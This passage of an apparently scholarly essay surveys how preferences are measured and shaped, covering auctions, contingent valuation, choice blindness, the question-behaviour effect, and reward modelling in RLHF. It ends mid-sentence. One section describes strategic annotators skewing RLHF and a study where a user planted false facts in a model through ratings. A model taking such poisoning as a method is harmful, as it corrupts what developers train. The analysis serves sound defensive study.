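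Economists call this second possibility shaping, and Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler found what looks like a clear case of it in 2001. In their ten-person auctions for coffee mugs, buyers' bids rose with repetition in groups where the second-highest bid set the price and fell in groups where the ninth-highest bid did. Sellers' asking prices moved the opposite way from buyers' bids in each kind of auction. These results are hard to explain if people were only discovering what a mug had been worth to them all along.

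Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, tried to remove this distortion by letting the median bid set the price. In their experiment, 175 students traded in groups of five or seven, with six rounds for each bet. The usual gap between selling and buying prices for the long shot shrank from £1.46 to £0.53, but preference reversals hardly changed. When the students were selling, 49 of them made the usual reversal at the start and 42 at the end, while the number making the opposite reversal rose from 10 to 19. When they were buying, the number making the usual reversal went from 39 to 41.

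The two results are compatible if the inconsistencies have different causes. Asking too much and bidding too little are bargaining habits, and an auction can discourage them because a seller who holds out for too much misses a good price. Someone who overvalues the long shot because she starts from its £18 prize may understand the auction perfectly, and it gives her no reason to reconsider. Plott's defenders can reply that the students didn't play the bets between rounds, so they practised trading without experiencing wins and losses.

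One reliable way to stop people reversing is to take their money each time they do it. In a 1990 experiment by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, 29 of 83 people reversed on the first pair of bets. After having to make a circle of trades that lost them money, five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third. But Loomes and colleagues point out that shoppers rarely meet anyone who exploits them so openly. The participants also had no chance of playing the bets, so they could learn to be consistent without considering which bets they preferred.

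In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) reports that he and his colleagues often found violations of expected-utility theory persisting after repeated, paid experience. Such results can't quite refute Plott's hypothesis, because it is always possible that people needed more practice. Kahneman complained in 1996 that Plott's approach simply assumes people are rational underneath whenever their behaviour doesn't show it. The hypothesis is most believable for things people buy often. It is of almost no help to a government trying to value a stretch of coastline, because nobody has repeated experience of buying one.

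### Putting a price on an oil spill

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alaska hired a team led by Richard Carson to estimate what the damage was worth to Americans who would never go there. The team interviewed 1,043 people about a plan to use escort ships to prevent another such spill over the next ten years. It asked how they would vote if the plan cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. About two-thirds said yes to $10 and a third to $120. The median household was willing to pay around $31, which came to $2.8 billion for the whole country.

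Exxon paid economists to examine the method, and their findings cast doubt on it. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people had been valuing birds, the last figure should have been much higher. Carson and others objected that the survey also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, all of which respondents could have seen as small.

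The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had to write rules for assessing spill damage, asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether surveys like these could be trusted. The panel's 1993 report said that they could give courts a starting point, provided that researchers followed strict guidelines. Among other things, researchers should:

- interview people in person
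- ask for a yes-or-no vote at a stated price instead of an open-ended amount
- ask what people would pay to prevent future damage, which gives lower figures than asking what compensation they would want
- remind them of their budgets and of similar places that remain unharmed
- let them decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did
- show that people will pay more when they get more.

Jerry Hausman, who had edited the Exxon-funded research, and Carson were still arguing about these surveys in 2012. Hausman's *From Dubious to Hopeless* says that respondents overstate what they would pay, that they give very different figures for what they would pay and what they would accept as compensation, and that their answers don't add up. If people would pay $20 to save one lake and then another $15 to save a second, they should pay $35 to save both, and he thinks surveys generally fail this test.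 He would rather have no survey figure and leave the valuation to experts. Carson replies in *A Practical Alternative When Prices Aren't Available* that most well-run surveys do find higher values for larger quantities, and that leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to valuing it at zero.

Hausman's adding-up test is the better one, because a figure can rise with quantity but by far too little. But Carson is right that experts have to get their values from somewhere. He can also cite a 1996 review in which he and his colleagues compared survey values with values implied by what people did, such as how far they travelled to a lake. Across 616 comparisons, the survey values averaged 89% of those implied by behaviour. No such check is possible for the Alaskan coast, because people who never go there leave no behaviour to compare.

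### How much people exaggerate when they don't have to pay

Experiments can ask one group what they would pay for something and make another group actually pay. The difference between the stated and actual amounts is called hypothetical bias. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined 29 such studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies and found that the ratio of stated to actual values averaged 2.6 but had a median of 1.35. A few very large overstatements pull up the average, so a factor of three is too high for the typical study.

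Researchers have tried several corrections. One, known as cheap talk, is a script that warns people about the bias before they answer. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor (1999) eliminated the gap this way in the laboratory, but List (2001) found that the warning worked on ordinary sports-card collectors and not on experienced dealers. Another correction is to ask people how sure they are. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) offered patients a diabetes management programme, some for real money and some hypothetically. The two groups' purchase rates were similar when only the hypothetical buyers who were "definitely sure" were counted, while cheap talk had no effect. However, the right cut-off for sureness varies from study to study, and a researcher with no real payments to compare can't tell where to set it.

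The most principled correction is to give the answer consequences. Carson, Groves and List (2014) had people vote on paying for a good and varied the chance that the vote would be binding. People said yes more often when that chance was zero, but any positive chance gave about the same result as certainty. This is encouraging for surveys that governments use, as long as respondents believe they are used.

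### Lying to the neighbours

Social pressure, as well as money, can lead people to misreport what they want. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls misreporting under social pressure "preference falsification". A villager who privately favours a reform may praise the old system if its critics lose friends. Kuran doesn't count someone who votes for her second choice because her favourite can't win, since her ballot is secret and she faces no social pressure.

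Pressure of this kind can hide how close a society is to changing. Suppose one villager will criticize the system alone, another will join once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on. After the first critic speaks, everyone else joins in turn. But if the second villager needs two others to speak first, the first critic remains alone, even though the villagers' private opinions are almost the same as in the first case. Kuran uses this reasoning to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone.

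When people are afraid to give their views, the remedy is privacy rather than payment. In a list experiment, researchers show one group four public figures and ask only how many of them they support. Another group sees the same list with one sensitive name added. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates support for that person without anyone having to reveal a view. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. They later warned that a longer list can by itself lower the count, so fear may not explain the whole gap between the list estimate and the direct answers.

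Kuran adds that lying can change what other people want. If everyone who dislikes an institution stays silent, their children never hear the case against it and may come to support it sincerely. A secret ballot will then accurately record the children's preference, which their parents' silence helped to create.

### Annotators with an agenda

An annotator who is paid by the hour and doesn't care how the model turns out has little reason to lie, but also little reason to think hard. One who does care can try to steer the model. Suppose five annotators rate how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Four of them say 4. The fifth wants a 6, but answering 6 would make the average only 4.4. If she says 10, the average is 5.2, which is closer to what she wants.

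*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that this problem affects existing methods for training on the preferences of varied annotators, including MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do as well as possible for the annotator it serves worst. With another method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case leave the group with almost no benefit when nearly the maximum was available. These proofs don't measure how often annotators act strategically. But *LLM Hypnosis* (Almog Hilel, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user could plant false facts in a model using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, if developers later trained on those ratings.

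The proposed defence relies on medians. In the example, the median is 4 whether the fifth annotator says 6 or 10, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median also ignores how strongly she feels. The 2025 proof shows that with k annotators, any method that fully rules out strategic lying may do k times worse than the best possible method.

All of these remedies, from random prices to medians, address misreporting. The remedies can work very well when people know what they want and understand the rules. Practice helps with some wants that people form while answering, but rewarding honesty cannot undo a change in what someone wants.

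## Does being asked change what people want afterwards?

Asking people about something can change what they do, though usually not by much, and people can act differently without wanting anything different. The best-known example comes from market research. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) compared Americans who had answered a survey question about whether they intended to buy a car with others who hadn't. Over the next six months, 3.3% of those who had answered bought a car, against 2.4% of the rest. For personal computers, the figures were 4.5% and 3.8%. Levav and Fitzsimons (2006) point out in *When Questions Change Behavior* that a single question had raised car purchases by more than 35%, in a sample of over 40,000 people. That increase amounts to less than one extra buyer for every hundred people who answered.

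Asking people whether they intend to buy something can make them more or less likely to buy it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, or the mere-measurement effect. In one study, when researchers repeatedly asked people who had little intention of buying, those people became less likely to buy. Experience with the product weakened both the increase and the decrease.

When being asked about a purchase leads people to buy, their preferences may not have changed. In a 1996 study, Gavan Fitzsimons and Vicki Morwitz found that after answering a general question about buying a car, car owners were more likely to buy the brand they already owned, and people without a car were more likely to buy one of the big brands. The question named no brand, so it probably prompted people to act on a liking they already had.

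### How large the question-behaviour effect is

Early studies found large effects. In 1980 Steven Sherman asked people in Indiana to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if someone asked them to. Nearly half said they would. When a caller made the real request a few days later, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that asking students whether they would vote the next day raised turnout by 25 percentage points. But Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the voting experiment in 2003 with a much larger sample and found no effect.

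Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of that size raises the share to about 61%. But small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, as happens when researchers publish only the studies that worked. Adding 18 presumed missing studies lowered the estimate to 0.15, or about 57% in the same example. The average effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than elsewhere (0.17), and larger among students (0.31) than among other people (0.12). Questions about risky or undesirable behaviour had no clear effect.

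*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomized trials about health, 43 in all, with about 104,000 people. The average effect was 0.06, which would raise a behavior's rate from 50% to about 53%. A test also indicated publication bias. Registering a trial's plans in advance makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. The average effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six trials registered this way and 0.09 in the other 37.

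The largest of the six involved 39,538 people in Scotland who were due an invitation to bowel-cancer screening. Some received the standard letter, and others also received a questionnaire about the test. The questionnaire didn't increase the number who took it. This is strong evidence against a large effect, though perhaps not for every kind of question. The questionnaire asked people how much they would regret missing the test, and a preregistered trial on organ donation also asked about regret. These two trials supplied about three-quarters of the people in the preregistered group. Wood and colleagues had already found that studies with questions about regret had an average effect of only 0.08, possibly because people resent such an obvious push.

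Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real, because it was 0.07 in the trials with the soundest methods, but they accept that publication bias could have produced it. A single questionnaire seems a poor way to change how people look after their health.

### Why a question might change behaviour

One explanation is that the question brings an attitude to mind, and people then act on it. This should make them choose more of what they like and less of what they dislike. Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004), in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, tested this on 285 American students with five Canadian candy bars not sold in the United States. Some students wrote down the reasons for their feelings about a bar that was popular on paper, and others did so for an unpopular one. Some of each group then said how likely they were to try a Canadian candy bar. Students who answered this general question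 were more likely to choose the popular bar if they had written about it, and less likely to choose the unpopular bar if they had written about that one.

Another explanation is that people want to be consistent. Someone who predicts that she will give blood may remember that she ought to and that she never has. The mismatch causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and she can relieve it by giving blood. If this explanation is right, asking should have the most effect on behaviour that people approve of but neglect. It should also have less effect on people who have just done an exercise that makes them feel good about themselves, and this second pattern has shown up in one experiment.

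The last main explanation is that people have to imagine doing something before they can predict whether they will do it, and that what they can easily imagine comes to seem likely. Levav and Fitzsimons had 99 students answer a survey and later offered them rice cakes or chocolate-chip cookies. Among students asked an irrelevant question about orange drinks, 92% took the cookies, compared with 65% of those asked how likely they were to eat fatty food that week and 38% of those asked how likely they were to *avoid* it. Most people have a low opinion of fatty food, so the students probably found it easier to picture themselves avoiding it. In another experiment, business students who had predicted their own flossing reported flossing an average of 6.25 times over the next two weeks, compared with 4.11 times in a control group and 4.23 among those who had predicted a classmate's flossing. These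 groups were small, with 23 to 51 people each.

None of the three accounts explains everything; a passing thought about cars, for example, can hardly explain a purchase months later. Van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir suggest in *Intention Superiority as a Mechanism of the Mere Measurement Effect* that an intention keeps the preferred brand active in memory until the person acts on it, after which the brand fades for a while. In their experiment, 76% of students who had answered a question about their intentions chose their favourite candy bar, against 57% of those who had answered a question about their attitudes. When students had to choose twice in a row, the intention question made them less likely to pick the favourite the second time, an effect that easier recall of an attitude would not produce.

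Wood and colleagues looked for an explanation of the effect across all 116 tests. Raters judged how favourable each sample's attitude probably was, how uncomfortable people would feel if they didn't do as they had said, and how naturally the question's wording fitted their attitude. Discomfort was unrelated to the size of the effect. Better-fitting wording went with smaller effects, the opposite of what that explanation predicts. More favourable attitudes, used to measure attitude recall, did predict larger effects but explained less than 0.1% of the variation. The test was weak because the raters were guessing what participants had felt. Researchers may also have been trying to explain two effects at once. *A critical review of question–behavior effect research* (2010) argues that predicting a virtuous act and being surveyed about shopping have fundamentally different effects.

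Why asking changes behaviour matters for judging whether it changes what people want. If questions only bring attitudes to mind, people want the same things as before but act on those wants more often. If people act to be consistent, the question moves them towards what they think they should do, whether or not they want to do it.

### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

Choosing is also a way of answering, and psychologists have long believed that it changes what people like. In 1956 Jack Brehm had women students rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, and then let each of them keep one of two. When they rated the products again, they tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was again cognitive dissonance, meaning that a woman who had given up a good lamp would feel better if she decided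 it wasn't so good.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that Brehm's experiment would give this result even if nobody's preferences changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains their argument using the example of two items that a person has rated the same. Ratings contain random error, so she may still like one item more than the other, and her choice is a clue to which one she prefers.

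Suppose that Elena's liking for the toaster is always 6 out of 10 and her liking for the lamp is always 4, but each rating she gives is either one point too high or one point too low, with equal chances. One day she rates both at 5. The researcher sees a tie and offers her a choice, and she takes the toaster. When she rates them again, the toaster will average 6 and the lamp will average 4. On average, the toaster gains a point and the lamp loses one, so the researcher records a two-point change in favour of the chosen item, although Elena's liking for each has stayed the same.

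Her choices don't have to be perfect for this to happen. If she takes the toaster 80% of the time and the lamp 20% of the time, the average change in favour of whatever she chose is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 points

If the researcher had tossed a coin to decide which item to call "chosen", the average change would have been zero. The choice produces the apparent change because it reveals which rating was too low.

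This suggests a simple control, in which people rate everything twice before choosing. A choice can't influence ratings already given, so any change between the two must come from the artefact. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* reports that Chen and Risen found as large a change in this order as in Brehm's. On that evidence, half a century of experiments might have shown nothing about whether choosing changes preferences.

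The evidence for the effect is stronger than that result suggested. If the usual order gives a change of 1.6 points and the control order gives 1.2, the 0.4-point difference is a real effect of choosing. Keisuke Izuma and colleagues found such a difference in 2010. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* also reported one, but only for choices that people remembered making.

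In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues removed the artefact in another way. They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too quickly to see, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols, so the choice couldn't reflect what people already liked. When people learned which destination they had supposedly picked, they rated it higher than before, but not when a computer had made the choice.

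*Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Adi Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman, combined 43 studies that controlled for the artefact and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Chen and Risen were right about the flaw in the older experiments, but choosing does seem to change liking somewhat.

### Defending a choice one never made

If people come to like what they have chosen, they might also come to like what they wrongly believe they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the fifteen rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Many explained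 why they preferred a woman they had just rejected. One man gave her earrings as a reason, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues named this choice blindness, and found it with food and drink as well as faces. In a 2010 supermarket study, they had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the rejected one when they tasted their choice again. Shoppers missed most of the swaps, and noticed no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

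People can fail to notice when their answers to moral questions have been reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. A patch of sticky paper on the clipboard reversed two of the statements when people turned the page, so someone who had called an act permissible now appeared to have condemned it. When they read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people in studies of moral and political attitudes notice between a third and a half of such changes as they happen. That is far more than in studies using faces, but at least half of the changes still go unnoticed at the time.

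Before the Swedish election of 2010, the same group tried the trick on voters. They altered people's answers about taxes, healthcare and other campaign issues so that left-wing voters seemed to agree with the right-wing coalition, and right-wing voters with the left-wing one. Voters corrected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted an overall score that placed them on the opposing side. When asked again how they would vote, 48% were open to switching sides. That figure includes people who were undecided from the start. It is also based on what voters said a few minutes after the trick, and the researchers didn't track how they voted in the election.

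In 2014, Johansson and colleagues tested whether the false choice affects later preferences, again with faces. After the swaps, people chose again from the same pairs, then rated each face by itself. They were more likely to choose the face they had first rejected if the experimenter had told them it was their choice, and they rated it as more attractive. Chen and Risen's artefact can't explain this, because it works in the opposite direction when the face labelled "chosen" is the one the person probably liked less. However, people may have missed the swaps mainly in pairs where they had little preference, and they would be most likely to change their minds about those pairs anyway.

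In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 140 participants gave their opinions on political issues, and the experimenters secretly reversed some of the answers. Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the other half also had to give reasons for them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. Opinions moved towards the false answers in both groups, but considerably more among people who had given reasons. Weak initial opinions can't easily explain this difference, because both groups had seen altered answers. A repeat with 232 people gave the same results. Apparently, much of the change came from people persuading themselves.

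### People who notice and say nothing

Some of the people in these experiments may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. A participant who suspects a mistake might not want to embarrass the experimenter, or might doubt her own memory. Wu cites recent pupil-size measurements suggesting that some people register a swap they never mention. In his own online experiment, 50 people compared chatbot answers, and nine of them described the trick afterwards although they hadn't objected to any swap. If silent noticing is common, some of what looks like choice blindness is politeness, and the 13% figure for faces is too low.

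Johansson and his colleagues had anticipated this. After the 2005 experiment, they asked people who had reported nothing odd whether they would notice if someone swapped their choices. Most were sure they would, and many were astonished to learn what had happened, a reaction that would be hard to fake out of politeness. The later changes in preference are also hard to explain if people silently noticed the swap, since a woman who knows she picked the other photograph has no reason to start liking the one she rejected. She might keep pretending in the next round of choices, but probably not when she rates the faces one by one at the end, or a week later.

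People also notice more swaps when they have examined their choice closely. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people describe in detail how they had decided. After these interviews, people noticed 80% of the swaps. Choice blindness may therefore occur because people usually pay little attention to how they decide, and it needn't mean that they have no access to that process.

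### How long the changes last

The effect of a question tends to fade. Wood and colleagues found smaller effects when more time had passed between the question and the behaviour, and Van Kerckhove and colleagues cite a study in which a survey led more customers to buy again but the increase soon shrank. Some effects last longer. Students who had answered questions about exercise were more likely to report exercising two months later (26% against 14%). Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2018), in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, mention a study in which questions about drinking cut consumption by 18% a year later. But these are single results from a literature with clear signs of publication bias, so they should carry little weight against the averages.

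The older evidence on choosing is inconsistent. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one experiment in which people's ratings of books shifted towards their choices straight away and were still shifted half an hour later. In another, people choosing between jobs liked the rejected job more after four minutes and the chosen job more after fifteen, and showed no change after ninety. Neither experiment controlled for Chen and Risen's artefact, which would produce a steady shift like the one for books, but not one that reversed and then disappeared, as it did for jobs. The best evidence that the change can last is a 2012 study in which Sharot and colleagues asked people to rate holiday destinations again two and a half to three years after choosing between them. The ratings still favoured the destinations people had chosen for themselves, but not those a computer had chosen for them.

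In a choice blindness study, Strandberg and colleagues found that participants' political opinions were still closer to the false answers attributed to them a week later. Nobody knows whether such changes survive a month of ordinary arguments with friends and family.

The three effects are hard to rank by size, because 0.06 measures how a question changes health behaviour and 0.4 measures how a choice changes ratings in a laboratory. But choosing seems to change wants more reliably than being asked does, at least when people like the options about equally. The experiments mostly use such options, where a small shift is enough to change the ranking, and they don't show that choosing could overturn a strong preference. Choice blindness can move people furthest, sometimes to the other side of a political question, but only if someone deceives them and they fail to notice. An honest survey doesn't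 deceive people, but it may ask them to give reasons for an answer they made up on the spot, and the Swedish experiments suggest that this could make the answer last.

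## How do machines learn preferences from people's answers?

Most systems assume that a person's answers come from hidden scores, and look for the scores that would make those answers most likely. In RLHF the reward model supplies the scores, and the Bradley-Terry model links them to the answers. If two replies to the same request have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

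Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to comfort a grieving friend, and the reward model scores reply A at 1.5 and reply B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that an annotator will pick A 73% of the time. Developers measure how far off such predictions are with a loss. For each comparison it is

loss = −log P(chosen reply over rejected reply)

The loss here is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. If 75 out of 100 annotators pick A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, where the formula gives 75%. A gap of 3 would predict 95% and raise the average loss from 0.56 to 0.80. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training in effect moves the predicted win rates towards the rates at which people picked each reply.

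Adding 10 to both scores would not change the predicted preference, since only the gap between the scores matters. A score of 11.5 therefore doesn't mean a reply is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, not by its raw scores.

### What the formula assumes about the annotator

The formula assumes that the annotator already values each reply at some fixed amount and that her answers differ from those values only by random noise. It also implies that how often A beats B and how often B beats C determine how often A beats C. If the first two rates are 75%, the third must be 90%. If C instead beats A 75% of the time, the formula's best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

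*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other limits. Annotators can't say that two replies are equally good, and each reply gets one score for all its qualities, even if it is safe but unhelpful. That score also stays the same whatever the alternative is, an assumption that the guest who declined the last apple would violate.

Evidence on preference reversals most clearly contradicts the assumption that errors in people's answers are random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but errors that tend in one direction become part of the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many annotators do this, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores.

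A 75% win rate also doesn't show what any individual annotator wants. Three-quarters of annotators might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or every annotator might lean slightly towards A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be defensible if an annotator's answers vary because she weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when the win rate comes from many people, the fitted score is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected and how the loss combines them.

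### Choosing the next question

RLHF usually needs many comparisons. A doctor advising one patient can ask only a few questions, so it matters which ones she asks. In active elicitation, a program starts with a prior, which is a probability for each utility function the person might have. It picks the question that should improve its decision most, updates the probabilities after the answer, and repeats this until another question would improve the decision too little to justify asking it.

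Suppose a travel site has to pick one of two tickets for Nadia, a cheap one or a dearer one with a carbon surcharge. It considers two candidate utility functions. If Nadia is green, the surcharge ticket is worth 1 to her and the cheap one 0, and if she is thrifty, it's the other way round. The site starts at 50% for each and assumes that people answer in line with their utilities 80% of the time. It asks whether she would pay the surcharge, and she says yes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is green is now

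(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Before the question is asked, each ticket has an expected utility of 0.5. After one answer, whichever it is, the ticket that now looks better has an expected utility of 0.8. The value of information is the difference, 0.3, and the question is worth asking if the time and annoyance it causes Nadia lower her utility by less than that. Three yeses in a row would raise the probability that she is green to 98.5%.

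*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this method to prenatal testing. Doctors at the time recommended testing to all women over 35, although the tests can cause a miscarriage and women differ in how they weigh that risk against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The prior came from the utility functions of 51 pregnant women in an earlier study. The program asked each woman to choose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles, and stopped when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation was small enough. The model had 108 possible outcomes, but with the looser of two stopping rules, the program asked only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. Its recommendations fell short of the best ones by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were fairly easy because they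 mostly avoided gambles near the point where a woman would be indifferent and her answers least reliable.

However, Chajewska and colleagues tested the program against utility functions that researchers had already recorded, and treated those as the truth. They themselves point out that different elicitation methods give very different results for the same person.

Their program also looked only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. After Nadia's first yes, a second question has no value by itself, because another yes would leave the site's choice unchanged and a no would only return its estimate to 50%, where neither ticket is better. But two more questions together are worth asking, because the majority of three answers is right 89.6% of the time. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, therefore treated the whole interview as one planning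 problem, in which each question carries a penalty, answers can be wrong, and the program plans several questions ahead. His early implementation often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which he blamed on crude approximations.

Boutilier also explicitly assumes that a question reveals something about the person's utility function and never changes it. He leaves utility functions that change over time to future work.

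### Growing confident in the wording

Nadia's answers might depend on what the site calls the surcharge, just as many of the Republicans answered differently when asked about a carbon "tax" or "offset". Suppose she has no settled view, and says no to 80% of questions about a tax and yes to 80% of questions about an offset. If the site always uses the word "tax", she will typically say no to eight of ten questions and yes to two. Each of the six extra noes multiplies the odds that she is thrifty by four, so the odds reach 4⁶ to 1, and the site calculates a probability of more than 99.9% that she is thrifty. If it had used "offset" instead, it would typically have calculated the same probability that she is green.

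The site does the arithmetic correctly both times, but it mistakenly treats ten answers to similarly worded questions as ten independent pieces of evidence, when the same wording influenced all of them. Asking more questions with that wording makes the error worse. If the site alternated the two words, her answers would split about evenly and its estimate would stay near 50%. That estimate better reflects the uncertainty, but the site still couldn't distinguish her from someone who answers at random. To discover that the label matters, the site would need to include a third possibility in its prior, that her answers depend on the label.

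Newer methods are better at choosing questions but still face this problem. *Preference Construction* (2025) plans several questions ahead and notes that the choice and order of questions significantly affect the outcome. It proposes Bayesian updating partly to reduce the effect of cognitive biases, but updating can't correct for a bias that the model leaves out.

### Language models as interviewers

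Older systems could ask only the kinds of questions their designers had built in. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write its own questions. It interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they liked, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like, and then predicted their answers to new cases. Some of the 388 participants answered open-ended or yes-or-no questions, and others judged examples GPT-4 had made up. A comparison group wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted.

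The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of final accuracy, and in seven of ten when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three domains, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Participants found being interviewed no more demanding than writing, and often less. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", which suggests he hadn't thought his rule through.

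Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 changed people's preferences. They compared people it had interviewed with people who had written a paragraph instead, and found no difference in how many said yes to each test case. The check could still have missed an effect. Each combination of method and domain had only 20 to 30 people, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The people who wrote a paragraph had also just put their preferences into words, so the comparison can't show whether being asked at all changes preferences.

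GPT-4 kept no explicit probabilities and chose its questions by following a prompt. Later systems combine language models with the older mathematical methods. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses questions by how much information they should yield, and it produced better film recommendations than a model that only followed a prompt. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) prioritizes questions whose answers also give information about a person's other preferences. *VISTA* (2026) picks the survey questions whose answers should best predict how someone will answer the questions that matter later, and it stops early for people whose answers are quickly informative.

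The film test used 200 written taste profiles, with a language model playing the user. The experimenter writes down a simulated user's preferences before the first question, so such tests can't show what happens when a person makes up her answer on the spot. Li and colleagues' simulated participants imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions.

### Learning from what people do

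A program can also learn by watching. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function, the goal that would explain it. This has advantages over copying the behaviour, because a car that has learned its driver's goal, such as arriving quickly and safely, can handle a road on which she has never driven.

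The program needs some assumption about how well people pursue their goals. A common one is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With two possible actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with values in place of scores. The assumption fails in the same way when mistakes are systematic. If a chess beginner loses her queen to the same trap in every game, a program that treats all mistakes as random will eventually infer that she wants to lose it.

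In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed what became known as the assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a machine play for the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and learns from what the person does. The machine therefore has a reason to find out the goal before it acts, and the person has a reason to teach it. For example, a gardener working alone would prune the nearest rose bush first, but with a robot watching, she might start with the bush that best shows where to cut.

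The model assumes that the person in the game knows the goal from the start, so it suits the resident who knows that the park is worth $90 a year to her but is a much poorer fit for the one who had no figure until the council asked. The machine also needs to know how the person's actions relate to their goal, including the mistakes they tend to make.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

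A machine can't work out what a person wants, or how her biases affect what she does, from her behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So whatever goal an observer proposes, some pattern of mistakes would make a person with that goal behave exactly as she does.

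They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites, but she calls in both cases.

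Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and show that three absurd accounts are among the simplest:

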